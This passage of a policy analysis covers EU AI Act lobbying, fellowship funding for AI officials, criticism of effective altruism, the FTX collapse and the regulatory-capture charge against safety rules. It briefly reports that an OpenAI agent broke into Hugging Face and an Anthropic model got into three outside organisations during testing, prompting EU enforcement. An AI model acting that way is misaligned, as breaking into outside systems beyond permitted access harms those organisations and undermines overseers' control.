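Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, is trying this on a small scale. Irwin reports that Moran is recruiting an AI specialist to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. The specialist will have the title "fellow" but will work directly for Moran, who sits on none of the committees that handle the major AI bills. Those committees have their own experts, but the majority party hires most of them, so many of the people who know the subject best may lose their jobs whenever control of the House changes.

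## Funders, fellows and officials in Brussels

Private donors also fund people who work on AI law in Brussels, but seldom while those people work in government. An American foundation can fund a fellow who works in a senator's office. In Europe, the same foundation mostly pays for training and a first job at a think tank, and some trainees later become officials paid by the European Commission.

### Where influence enters

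An advocate in Washington needs just one member of Congress to introduce a bill. In the EU, only the Commission can formally propose a law, so an advocate has to either persuade its officials before they draft it or try to change the draft afterwards.

| Stage | Who decides | Nearest equivalent in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Commission officials | A sponsor's staff and the drafting lawyers |
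| Parliament's version | Rapporteurs (the members who lead work on a law) and their advisers | Committee chairs and their staff |
| The Council's version | National ministers and their negotiators | Loosely, the Senate |
| Final text | Parliament and Council, with the Commission mediating | House and Senate leaders settling a final bill |
| Guidance and codes of practice | The Commission, after hearing experts, companies and nonprofits | An agency writing rules |
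| Enforcement on general-purpose models | The AI Office | A federal regulator |

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. Officials still had detailed work to do on the legal text after the deal, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*.

Companies lobbied effectively through national governments in the Council. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes how the French start-up Mistral AI put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations. O then played a key role in getting the French government to oppose rules for foundation models. A small nonprofit may know nobody in the French government, so it can fail to win support there even if it writes an excellent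 brief for a rapporteur in Brussels.

Lobbying continues after a law passes. The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. That March, Meyer (2025) reported that legislators who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission would water it down.

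Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. This makes a few dozen officials very important to AI safety advocates. An advocate who embarrasses himself in one congressional office can try hundreds of others, but the AI Office has only one safety unit.

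### The Future of Life Institute and general-purpose AI

The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, just as work on the Commission's draft AI Act was starting. The draft mainly sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suited a program that screens job applications but not a language model with thousands of uses. If the law ignored such models, its duties would fall on the hospital or bank that built a product with one, rather than on the developer who knew how it worked. The institute wanted the Act to cover the developer too.

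Politico profiled the campaign in November 2022. According to NEWS.am's retelling of the profile, the institute had only three people in Brussels but had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and won arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right German legislator Axel Voss on the Act, called the team "rather pragmatic" and said it had "legal and technical expertise". He also found it "a bit too worried about technology".

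People in Brussels had reasons to be wary of the institute. Its best-known patron, Elon Musk, had just bought Twitter and had drawn regulators' attention by dismissing much of its staff. The institute also had ties to effective altruism, and some people worried that it would distract legislators from more pressing problems with talk of unlikely threats.

Preparation seems to have outweighed these suspicions. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who led the team, raised problems that a legislator's adviser could check in the text. For example, the Commission wanted to ban AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" methods, and Brakel thought that word left loopholes. Dragos Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs, was soon pushing for a wider ban. For the final negotiations, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) offered recommendations on definitions, outside assessments,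 loopholes and the powers of an AI Office. The institute also runs a reference website on the Act, which it says more than 60,000 professionals use every week. Brakel's team worked on a text that legislators already had to finish, whereas the Center for AI Policy in Washington had written a whole bill and then looked for a sponsor.

The institute also had allies who didn't share its worries about extinction. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others argued that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI, and more than 50 people and organisations signed their brief. Many signatories cared about present harms such as discrimination, so a legislator could support including general-purpose AI in the Act without taking a position on superintelligence.

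The final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risk. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls this distinction unique among AI laws. It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused, because legislators would probably have turned to general-purpose models in 2023 even without Brakel. ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council finalised its version of the Act. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting for the Commission, says this created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*.

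Even in the profile, Brakel does some overclaiming. He told Politico that an algorithm trained to maximise engagement had led to the storming of the US Capitol, an event with many causes. Four months later, the same institute was careless with the pause letter, and Tudorache, who had been receptive to its point about manipulation, thought the proposed pause alarmist. An organisation can evidently be competent in one office and careless in another, and policymakers can value its legal drafting while rejecting its slogans.

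### The Talos Fellowship

The Talos Fellowship, formerly the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, is the closest European counterpart to Horizon's programme in Washington. It started in 2022 and aims to launch European policy careers that reduce risks from AI. Fellows take an eight-week online course and then spend a week in Brussels. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes that week's workshops on the EU policy cycle and on pitching a policy, and talks by people from the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and the Future of Life Institute. The most recent summit was due to run from 3 to 9 October 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026).

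Talos also pays for some fellows to do a placement of four to six months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Most hosts are think tanks. The hosts include AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, but also the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights, and the Open Markets Institute, which opposes corporate monopolies.

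Talos Network (2024) reported that applications to its fellowship rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for spring 2025. It planned to take 35 to 40 fellows over two rounds, or roughly one for every 50 applicants. A year later it counted 58 of 83 alumni, or 70%, in jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. Several work at the AI Office, and one co-chaired a working group on the Code of Practice.

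Most of the money has come from Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records a grant of $662,378, and Good Ventures lists two grants totaling $1,493,840. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a grant of $129,000 for the fellowship (*Talos Network*, 2026). The institute also provides speakers and offers the fellows placements.

In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Talos Network wrote that its narrow funding was probably the biggest obstacle to new placements. It said that European governments and think tanks can be sensitive about who pays outside fellows, and that some have rules against taking people fully funded by a single American donor. It asked other donors for €200,000 for placements in government institutions. At its own price of €20,000 for six months, that would pay for ten junior fellows.

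In Washington, the dispute over fellows' funding began after they had started work in congressional offices. In Europe, the hosts' own rules block some placements before they start. Talos alumni who join the AI Office go through the Commission's hiring process and receive a public salary. Some other officials are on loan from national governments, including a policy officer from Norway's digital ministry, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. The objection that a donor is paying someone to work on a law is therefore much weaker in Brussels. But an official may keep the views and friends he acquired as a fellow long after his stipend ends. This could matter now that the AI Office is questioning Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor.

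None of these figures shows how good the fellows are at policy work. Talos points to a 2025 survey in which it ranked second as a source of AI policy talent, but 80,000 Hours, which ran the survey, asked AI safety organisations about their hiring needs, so the results don't show what Commission officials think. A reader of the 2025 appeal raised the harder question of whether Talos fellows reduce extinction risk more than the people employers would otherwise have hired.

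### The objection to effective altruists in the AI Office

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that its focus on catastrophe "holds increasing sway". He contrasted this focus with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. The next day, The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI to help it watch for loss of control. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, had said on a podcast the previous year that people should "freak out" about AI.

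An official's link to effective altruism can mean anything from a lifelong commitment to a single training course, so it doesn't show how they would choose between two risks. Critics of the movement have explained in more detail why that choice worries them.

Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, objects to how effective altruists compare risks by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. If the size includes countless future generations, even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today.

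Suppose an official has time for one investigation. She could look into a model that gives thousands of people false legal advice, or into a flaw that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to human extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the expected loss from the flaw is 8,000 lives. If she adds a trillion future people, it rises to about a million lives, and the harm from false legal advice can never outweigh it. But nobody has observed how often such flaws cause extinction. If her guess is a hundred times too high, the expected loss among people alive now falls from 8,000 lives to 80.

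Müller and Spielkamp call this false precision. They also suspect that the method neglects dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies until governments could no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They admit that showing such a bias would take more research. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they consider tests for biological and nuclear dangers justified. Separately, they argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies. Their main example of effective altruists gaining influence through staff is the fellow in US Senator Martin Heinrich's office, so it is weak evidence about Brussels.

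The Brussels think tank CEPS had made a similar case in January 2024 in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*. It argued that good policymaking discounts effects that are distant or may never happen, while longtermists, who give priority to the far future, refuse to discount at all and so can't weigh survival against education, health or the good that AI might do. CEPS was relieved that EU regulators "have not been swayed" by alarm about the Act. It wrote this more than two years before enforcement began and has since hosted Talos fellows.

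The argument about discounting is weaker if the danger is close. At a rate of 3% a year, a harm five years away still counts 86% as much as the same harm today. Many AI safety advocates expect the danger within a decade, so someone who cares only about people alive today could share their priorities. CEPS also wrote that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act" with concrete rules. That description doesn't fit the Future of Life Institute, which had spent more than two years trying to make those rules stricter.

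### The reply from the law and from hiring

Officials who look for catastrophic risks are following the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to take measures against losing control of the models. This answers the charge that effective altruists brought the subject in from outside. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* counts the concentration of power in a few companies among the systemic risks. Officials are therefore allowed, but not required, to put catastrophes first.

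The timetable, which effective altruists in the safety unit didn't set, also makes catastrophic risks more prominent. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare decisions, where many rights groups see the most urgent harm. National authorities will enforce most of those rules, and legislators have delayed some of the key ones. Certain users of high-risk systems won't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights until December 2027, 16 months after the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

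Recent events have given the Office good reason to ask about control. Its first known enforcement steps concern the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. An official with no interest in the far future would probably have sent those requests too.

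The Office also has few experts to choose from. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens and often wait months for an answer, and some take other jobs in the meantime. The safety unit still had no head. Transformer is not neutral, since its publisher gets money from the Future of Life Institute and the founder of Talos left to run that publisher. But Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the salaries "don't compete".

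According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the safety unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff by spring 2026, and most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Effective altruists have spent years paying people to study how advanced AI could go wrong. If the Commission wants people with that expertise and can't match industry salaries, it will hire many with links to the movement even if it ignores their beliefs and selects only for skill. This explains the links without any plan to capture the Office, but there is still a risk that colleagues with similar training will overlook the same things.

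The Commission has given other views a place in its advisory bodies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch in November. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long studied extreme risks, chairs the Act's Scientific Panel. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, so people who worry about catastrophe may still have more influence there than rights groups do.

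### Competence and priorities

Müller and Spielkamp object to what effective altruists care about and how they compare risks. Bertuzzi is also concerned with which risks come first. CEPS comes closer to questioning competence when it calls longtermist advice "methodologically flawed", but it is criticizing the theory of discounting, not errors by particular advisers. None of them accuses a named official of misreading the Act or mishandling an investigation. Better training wouldn't satisfy these critics, because a more skilled official with the same priorities would pursue them more effectively.

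There is very little public evidence on advocates' competence. Zenner's praise of the Future of Life Institute is one adviser's opinion from 2022, and the figures on Talos alumni come from Talos. Commission officials rarely discuss visitors in public, so an advocate could have a disastrous meeting without outsiders hearing about it.

Politicians have mostly complained that the AI Office does too little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, Voss said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. The think tank Pour Demain, which has hosted Talos fellows, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

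The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may provide better evidence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers told Constantin's readers to expect a dispute. If the Office demands more than the law allows and loses in court, its critics can point to a specific mistake, though even if it wins, they can still argue that it should have investigated something else.

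## The FTX collapse and its effect on AI safety advocates

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have stolen billions of dollars from its customers. He was then probably the best-known effective altruist, and FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations. AI safety advocates had no part in the fraud, but some had taken his money or belonged to the same social circles, and their opponents still bring him up.

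### How FTX failed

Customers used FTX to buy, sell and bet on cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and he assured customers and investors that FTX gave it no special treatment. According to *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he told a colleague to change FTX's code so that Alameda could run a negative balance and draw on a $65 billion credit line. The money Alameda spent this way came from customers' deposits.

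In June 2022, after cryptocurrency prices crashed, Alameda's lenders demanded repayment. Alameda repaid $6.5 billion, almost 70% of which belonged to FTX's customers. On 2 November a leaked Alameda balance sheet appeared online, and customers began to withdraw their funds. Five days later Bankman-Fried tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." Hours earlier he had privately told colleagues that FTX was $8.1 billion short. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted him a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*.

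Bankman-Fried worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism before he founded Alameda, and he became the most famous example of earning to give. The people he funded had little chance of detecting the fraud. He lied even to professional investors who asked whether Alameda got special treatment. But effective altruists could have avoided holding up one young billionaire as a role model, so they were partly responsible for the damage to their reputation.

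### Donations to both parties

Bankman-Fried reported $39.9 million in political contributions in his own name in 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call. He gave much more through two FTX executives. Nishad Singh donated to the left and Ryan Salame to the right, because Bankman-Fried didn't want to look like a left-wing partisan or have his name publicly attached to Republicans.

Published totals for the illegal donations differ. Fortune (2023) reported that the February 2023 indictment alleged more than 300 illegal contributions worth tens of millions of dollars and cited an internal spreadsheet listing over $100 million. After the trial, the U.S. Attorney's Office put the unlawful donations at more than $100 million and called them probably the largest campaign finance offence ever. No jury ruled on the campaign finance charge, because the Bahamas hadn't extradited Bankman-Fried on it. But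 prosecutors presented the evidence at his fraud trial, and Singh and Salame both pleaded guilty to conspiring to break campaign finance law.

Some of the money was meant to win friendlier cryptocurrency laws. Salame told a confidant that the aim was to "weed out" opponents of crypto in both parties. Bankman-Fried also wanted the government to spend more on preventing pandemics, a common priority among effective altruists, and he partly financed an advocacy group called Guarding Against Pandemics. The Democratic pollster David Shor, who had known Bankman-Fried's circle before they were rich, told HuffPost that they "really were genuinely obsessed with preventing pandemics". Both motives may have been real, but the collapse gave legislators who had discussed pandemics with Bankman-Fried reason to question his sincerity.

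### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Bankman-Fried's largest known bet on a single candidate was Carrick Flynn, who had almost no political experience when he ran for Congress in a new Oregon district in 2022. Flynn described his expertise as pandemic preparedness and artificial intelligence, according to the public broadcaster GPB.

Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by Bankman-Fried, spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn in the Democratic primary. That was about half of its election spending through late July, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). It spent nearly $940,000 more against his rival Andrea Salinas, the only Democrat it opposed. Willamette Week (2022) found another $846,000 that reached the race through Justice Unites Us, a super PAC created to support Asian Americans in politics. Flynn is white, and voters learned the source of that money only after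 the primary. The three sums total about $12.3 million.

Other Democrats resented this months before FTX failed. One of Flynn's opponents, Matt West, filed a complaint accusing him of illegally coordinating with Bankman-Fried. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that the two had never met. When a super PAC allied with Nancy Pelosi also backed Flynn, a critic told Axios that the PAC "shouldn’t have interfered in a nine-way primary at all" (*Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*, 2022).

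Flynn lost the primary to Salinas, who won the seat on 8 November 2022, three days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The movement's biggest political donor had spent almost a million dollars attacking someone who was about to enter Congress. This was the kind of political misjudgement that inexperienced advocates make, and it would have been one even if the money had been earned honestly.

Protect Our Future's money didn't reliably gain allies either. The group also supported Valerie Foushee, who won her primary but was dismissing existential risks as science fiction by the end of 2023.

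### Lost and reclaimed money

FTX's collapse removed one of the largest sources of money for AI safety. DeepLearning.AI's *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites New York Times figures showing that FTX had given or promised $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this as an investment, which left around $30 million for the others, an average of roughly $430,000 each. Many of the grants came from the Future Fund, which FTX executives had launched to benefit humanity's long-term future. It gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $1.5 million to Cornell University.

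The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. Grantees worried that they would have to return money they had received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover its recent gifts to repay creditors. Some had to. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. In October 2023, the estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about roughly $6.5 million in payments.

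Anthropic fared much better. The U.S. Attorney's Office lists it among the investments Bankman-Fried made with customers' money, but Anthropic kept the cash, and in 2024 the FTX estate sold the shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion.

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a mid-2023 summary, reports that fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered apart from the loss of FTX itself, though its evidence is mainly anecdotes from fundraisers. The loss left AI safety groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Less than a year after the collapse, Politico's investigation into AI fellows focused on that dependence on a single billionaire's money.

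### Politicians who had taken donations

FTX's new managers asked candidates, committees and charities to repay what its executives had given them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). The same article quotes a consultant telling one of the executives that being "the center left face of our spending" would mean giving "for transactional purposes". Recipients who had taken such a donation as a sign of shared values could now see that it may have been transactional.

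CoinDesk (2024) reported that 251 candidates had returned a little over $3 million by March 2024, an average of about $12,000 each. That was about 3% of the $100 million, though much of the total had gone to political committees rather than candidates. For most members of Congress, returning the money was probably a minor embarrassment.

There is little sign that policymakers punished AI safety advocates for the FTX collapse. In 2023, congressional offices took on fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, Max Tegmark spoke at a Senate forum, and the White House used RAND's recommendations in its executive order on AI. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and policymakers suddenly wanted to hear about AI. Advocates could therefore have gained access overall even if the collapse lost them some. Nobody appears to have tested for this hidden loss by comparing legislators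 who took FTX money with similar ones who didn't, and checking which group later met more AI safety advocates or sponsored more of their bills.

### What the surveys measured

Most of the evidence on FTX's reputational effect comes from surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism. In December 2022, it surveyed 1,312 effective altruists about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. A mid-2023 summary gives the fall as 0.5 to 1 point.

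Individual responses varied a lot around that average. Among the 951 people who gave ratings for both dates, satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%, according to a breakdown posted below the summary. In the full sample, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, while 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles. People who prioritized causes such as AI risk were less worried than those who prioritized global poverty.

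A year later, the same researchers surveyed 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 to 6.77, but FTX was no longer the main complaint. Of the respondents who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, compared with 22% who named the movement's choice of causes.

The follow-up also casts some doubt on the first result. People who took both surveys rated their satisfaction at 7.4 just after the collapse, but later remembered it as 6.9. Their memory of how satisfied they had been before the collapse may be no more accurate. Both surveys also missed anyone who had left the movement in disgust.

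Most outsiders had not noticed effective altruism's connection to FTX. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities had university students interviewed about effective altruism. Of the 233 who had encountered it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. These questions would miss students who had heard of effective altruism years earlier and thought less of it because of FTX. In surveys of the American public, about 99% of people who knew of effective altruism didn't mention FTX, and their attitudes to the movement remained positive.

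None of these surveys sampled policymakers, who had closer ties to Bankman-Fried than students did. Hundreds of politicians and political groups had taken his money, and some of their staff had met him. The most relevant result therefore comes from the few members of the public who knew of both effective altruism and FTX. They rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower than people who knew only of effective altruism did. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group rated it lower than about 93% of the second group did.

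The estimate is very uncertain because so few people had heard of both effective altruism and FTX. Those who had may also have disliked the movement before the collapse. Still, a typical committee aide in 2023 had more in common with this group than with a student who had never heard of Bankman-Fried. The mid-2023 summary mentions claims that people who worked in policy were "unusually spooked", and calls them plausible. But one of its writers suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much anyone else cared.

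### His name in attacks on AI safety

In December 2023, Politico's portrait of effective altruists in Washington mentioned Bankman-Fried mainly as colourful background. By September 2026, some critics were basing their case mainly on him.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) pointed out that Bankman-Fried had led a funding round for Anthropic. He also wrote that the nonprofits supporting Dario Amodei's proposals belong to one circle of friends with the same financial interests, and that their independence is "entirely made up". He quoted a post in which a group called the Innovation Council accused Amodei of "copying literally the exact same tactics used by Sam Bankman-Fried" and put the 2022 round at $580 million.

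Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic is documented, so "financial godfather" exaggerates something true. "Spiritual godfather" is harder to defend, because former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic the year before he invested. Strom offers no evidence that the nonprofits share Anthropic's financial interests. Many of them have never received money from FTX, and some, including ControlAI, want to ban what Anthropic says it may build.

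Critics on the right and left have revived the connection. *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026), a conservative critique in the Washington Examiner, calls the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite". Two weeks later, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) attacked it from the left as a justification for oligarchy. Both publications filed the articles under Bankman-Fried's name. Even neutral explainers mention him. Scribner calls him the movement's former "standard bearer", and Curi and Caputo, who obtained the hostile White House memo, call him its "most notorious grifter".

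### New opponents or a new argument

The 2026 attacks came mostly from people with other reasons to oppose AI safety advocates. Nolan and Forlini attribute the administration's hostility to its fear of losing ground to China and of a slowdown that could hurt the stock market. The White House memo mentioned Bankman-Fried but didn't tie him to its main charges, so removing his name would not have changed its argument. Strom relies on Bankman-Fried far more, but he also thinks the alarm about AI is largely manipulation, and he would presumably think so even if FTX had not collapsed.

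No member of Congress appears to have said publicly that the FTX collapse changed their mind about AI. Some may have been put off without saying so, especially Democrats who had to return donations or who had watched the Oregon primary. But the public evidence suggests that the collapse mainly gave an argument to people who were already opposed.

The collapse may also have done harm by changing how effective altruists behaved. In the follow-up survey, 31% said they had stopped using the movement's name while still promoting its ideas or projects. This is understandable, and the name is irrelevant in many meetings. But if a staffer finds out that an advocate avoided mentioning it, the advocate can lose more trust than they would have by being honest, as with silence about extinction.

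An argument that mostly appeals to existing opponents can still influence people who haven't made up their minds. The FTX collapse did little damage among the public in 2023 because hardly anyone knew of both FTX and effective altruism. Someone who first read about effective altruism during the attacks of September 2026 may well have read about Bankman-Fried in the same article. That person might come to distrust effective altruists but still worry about AI. Nolan and Forlini note that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began.

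## The charge that safety rules serve the leading AI companies

Many critics with no interest in FTX distrust AI safety advocates because they think strict rules would shield the largest AI companies from competition, and that advocates are helping those companies, intentionally or not. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests. A staffer who suspects it may discount warnings even from an advocate who has made no mistakes and takes no company's money.

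### How a safety rule could help a large company

The argument has four steps:

1. The leading AI companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They, or advocates who share their concern, propose expensive safety rules.
3. Only large companies can afford to comply.
4. Smaller competitors close or never start, so the warnings protect the companies that issued them.

Rules hurt small companies most when compliance costs every company the same amount. Suppose a rule requires each AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.2% of its sales on compliance. A start-up with $50 million in sales would spend 40%, enough to turn a $10 million profit into a $10 million loss. If the start-up closed and its customers moved to the large company, the large company would gain $50 million in sales. If it kept half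 of that as profit, it would be $5 million better off than without the rule, even after paying the $20 million for compliance.

An exemption for developers with less than $500 million in sales would reverse this. The start-up would pay nothing and keep its customers, while the large company would be $20 million poorer. But a company whose sales grew from $490 million to $510 million would lose the exemption and owe as much as it had gained in sales.

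Licensing, which requires a company to get the government's permission to build or release a model, causes delay as well as cost. If officials take six months to decide, a large company can keep selling its older models, but a start-up with five months of cash left will run out of money before it gets an answer.

### The critics and the companies' replies

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted to require licences for work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, objected. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. That is true of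 a licence limited to the most capable models, but even that would apply to a start-up just as it began to catch up.

The leading companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". RAND's Jason Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and joined the trust that oversees Anthropic in the same year. He promoted a policy that Anthropic's co-founder had publicly rejected, which is some evidence that he was not working for the company's benefit.

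The best-known version of the capture argument comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrowed an old comparison with the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers profited by selling illegal alcohol. In his version, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and points out that the biggest American banks grew even larger after the banking reforms of 2010.

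Andreessen adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm is probably a bootlegger too. By that standard, so is an investor who profits when start-ups escape regulation. But he accepts that people's arguments need an answer whatever their motives. In his comparison, the Baptists can also be right, so even a clear case of regulatory capture wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary.

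In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the possibility that both sides were being hypocritical, since Sacks and some of his colleagues came from wealthy technology circles and Anthropic was raising billions to advance a technology it said it feared.

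A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) pointed to SB 53, a California law on safety plans that Anthropic had supported. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Its own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. Amodei also said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This is less convincing, since a start-up that buys Anthropic's models usually doesn't compete with Anthropic.

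Sacks was not persuaded. He repeated the charge in August 2026 and warned of long queues of models waiting for approval, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn agreed that large companies can comply more easily, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison works only if following AI rules costs a small AI company about the same share of its income as a kitchen inspection costs a restaurant.

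### The proposed slowdown of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Critics on the left suspected a financial motive. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. The article called the companies' plans for a shared standards body "cartelization". The next day, in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, Dayen (2026) argued that slowing down would suit the two companies but hurt their suppliers and Wall Street.

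Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If one halves its spending alone, it saves $5 billion but may lose its customers. If both do so, each saves $5 billion and neither falls behind. A joint cut would appeal to a company that was short of money, but also to one that wanted more time for safety work and couldn't risk cutting spending alone. No one can tell from the proposal which motive a company has.

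This complaint differs from Andreessen's. If the leading companies slowed down, start-ups would have more time to catch up, and customers would probably lose out by getting worse models for the same price.

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September and want to represent all American subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They claim that the companies formed an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

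The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for safety rules or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety, so he evidently doesn't think the danger is invented. To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not be enough evidence.

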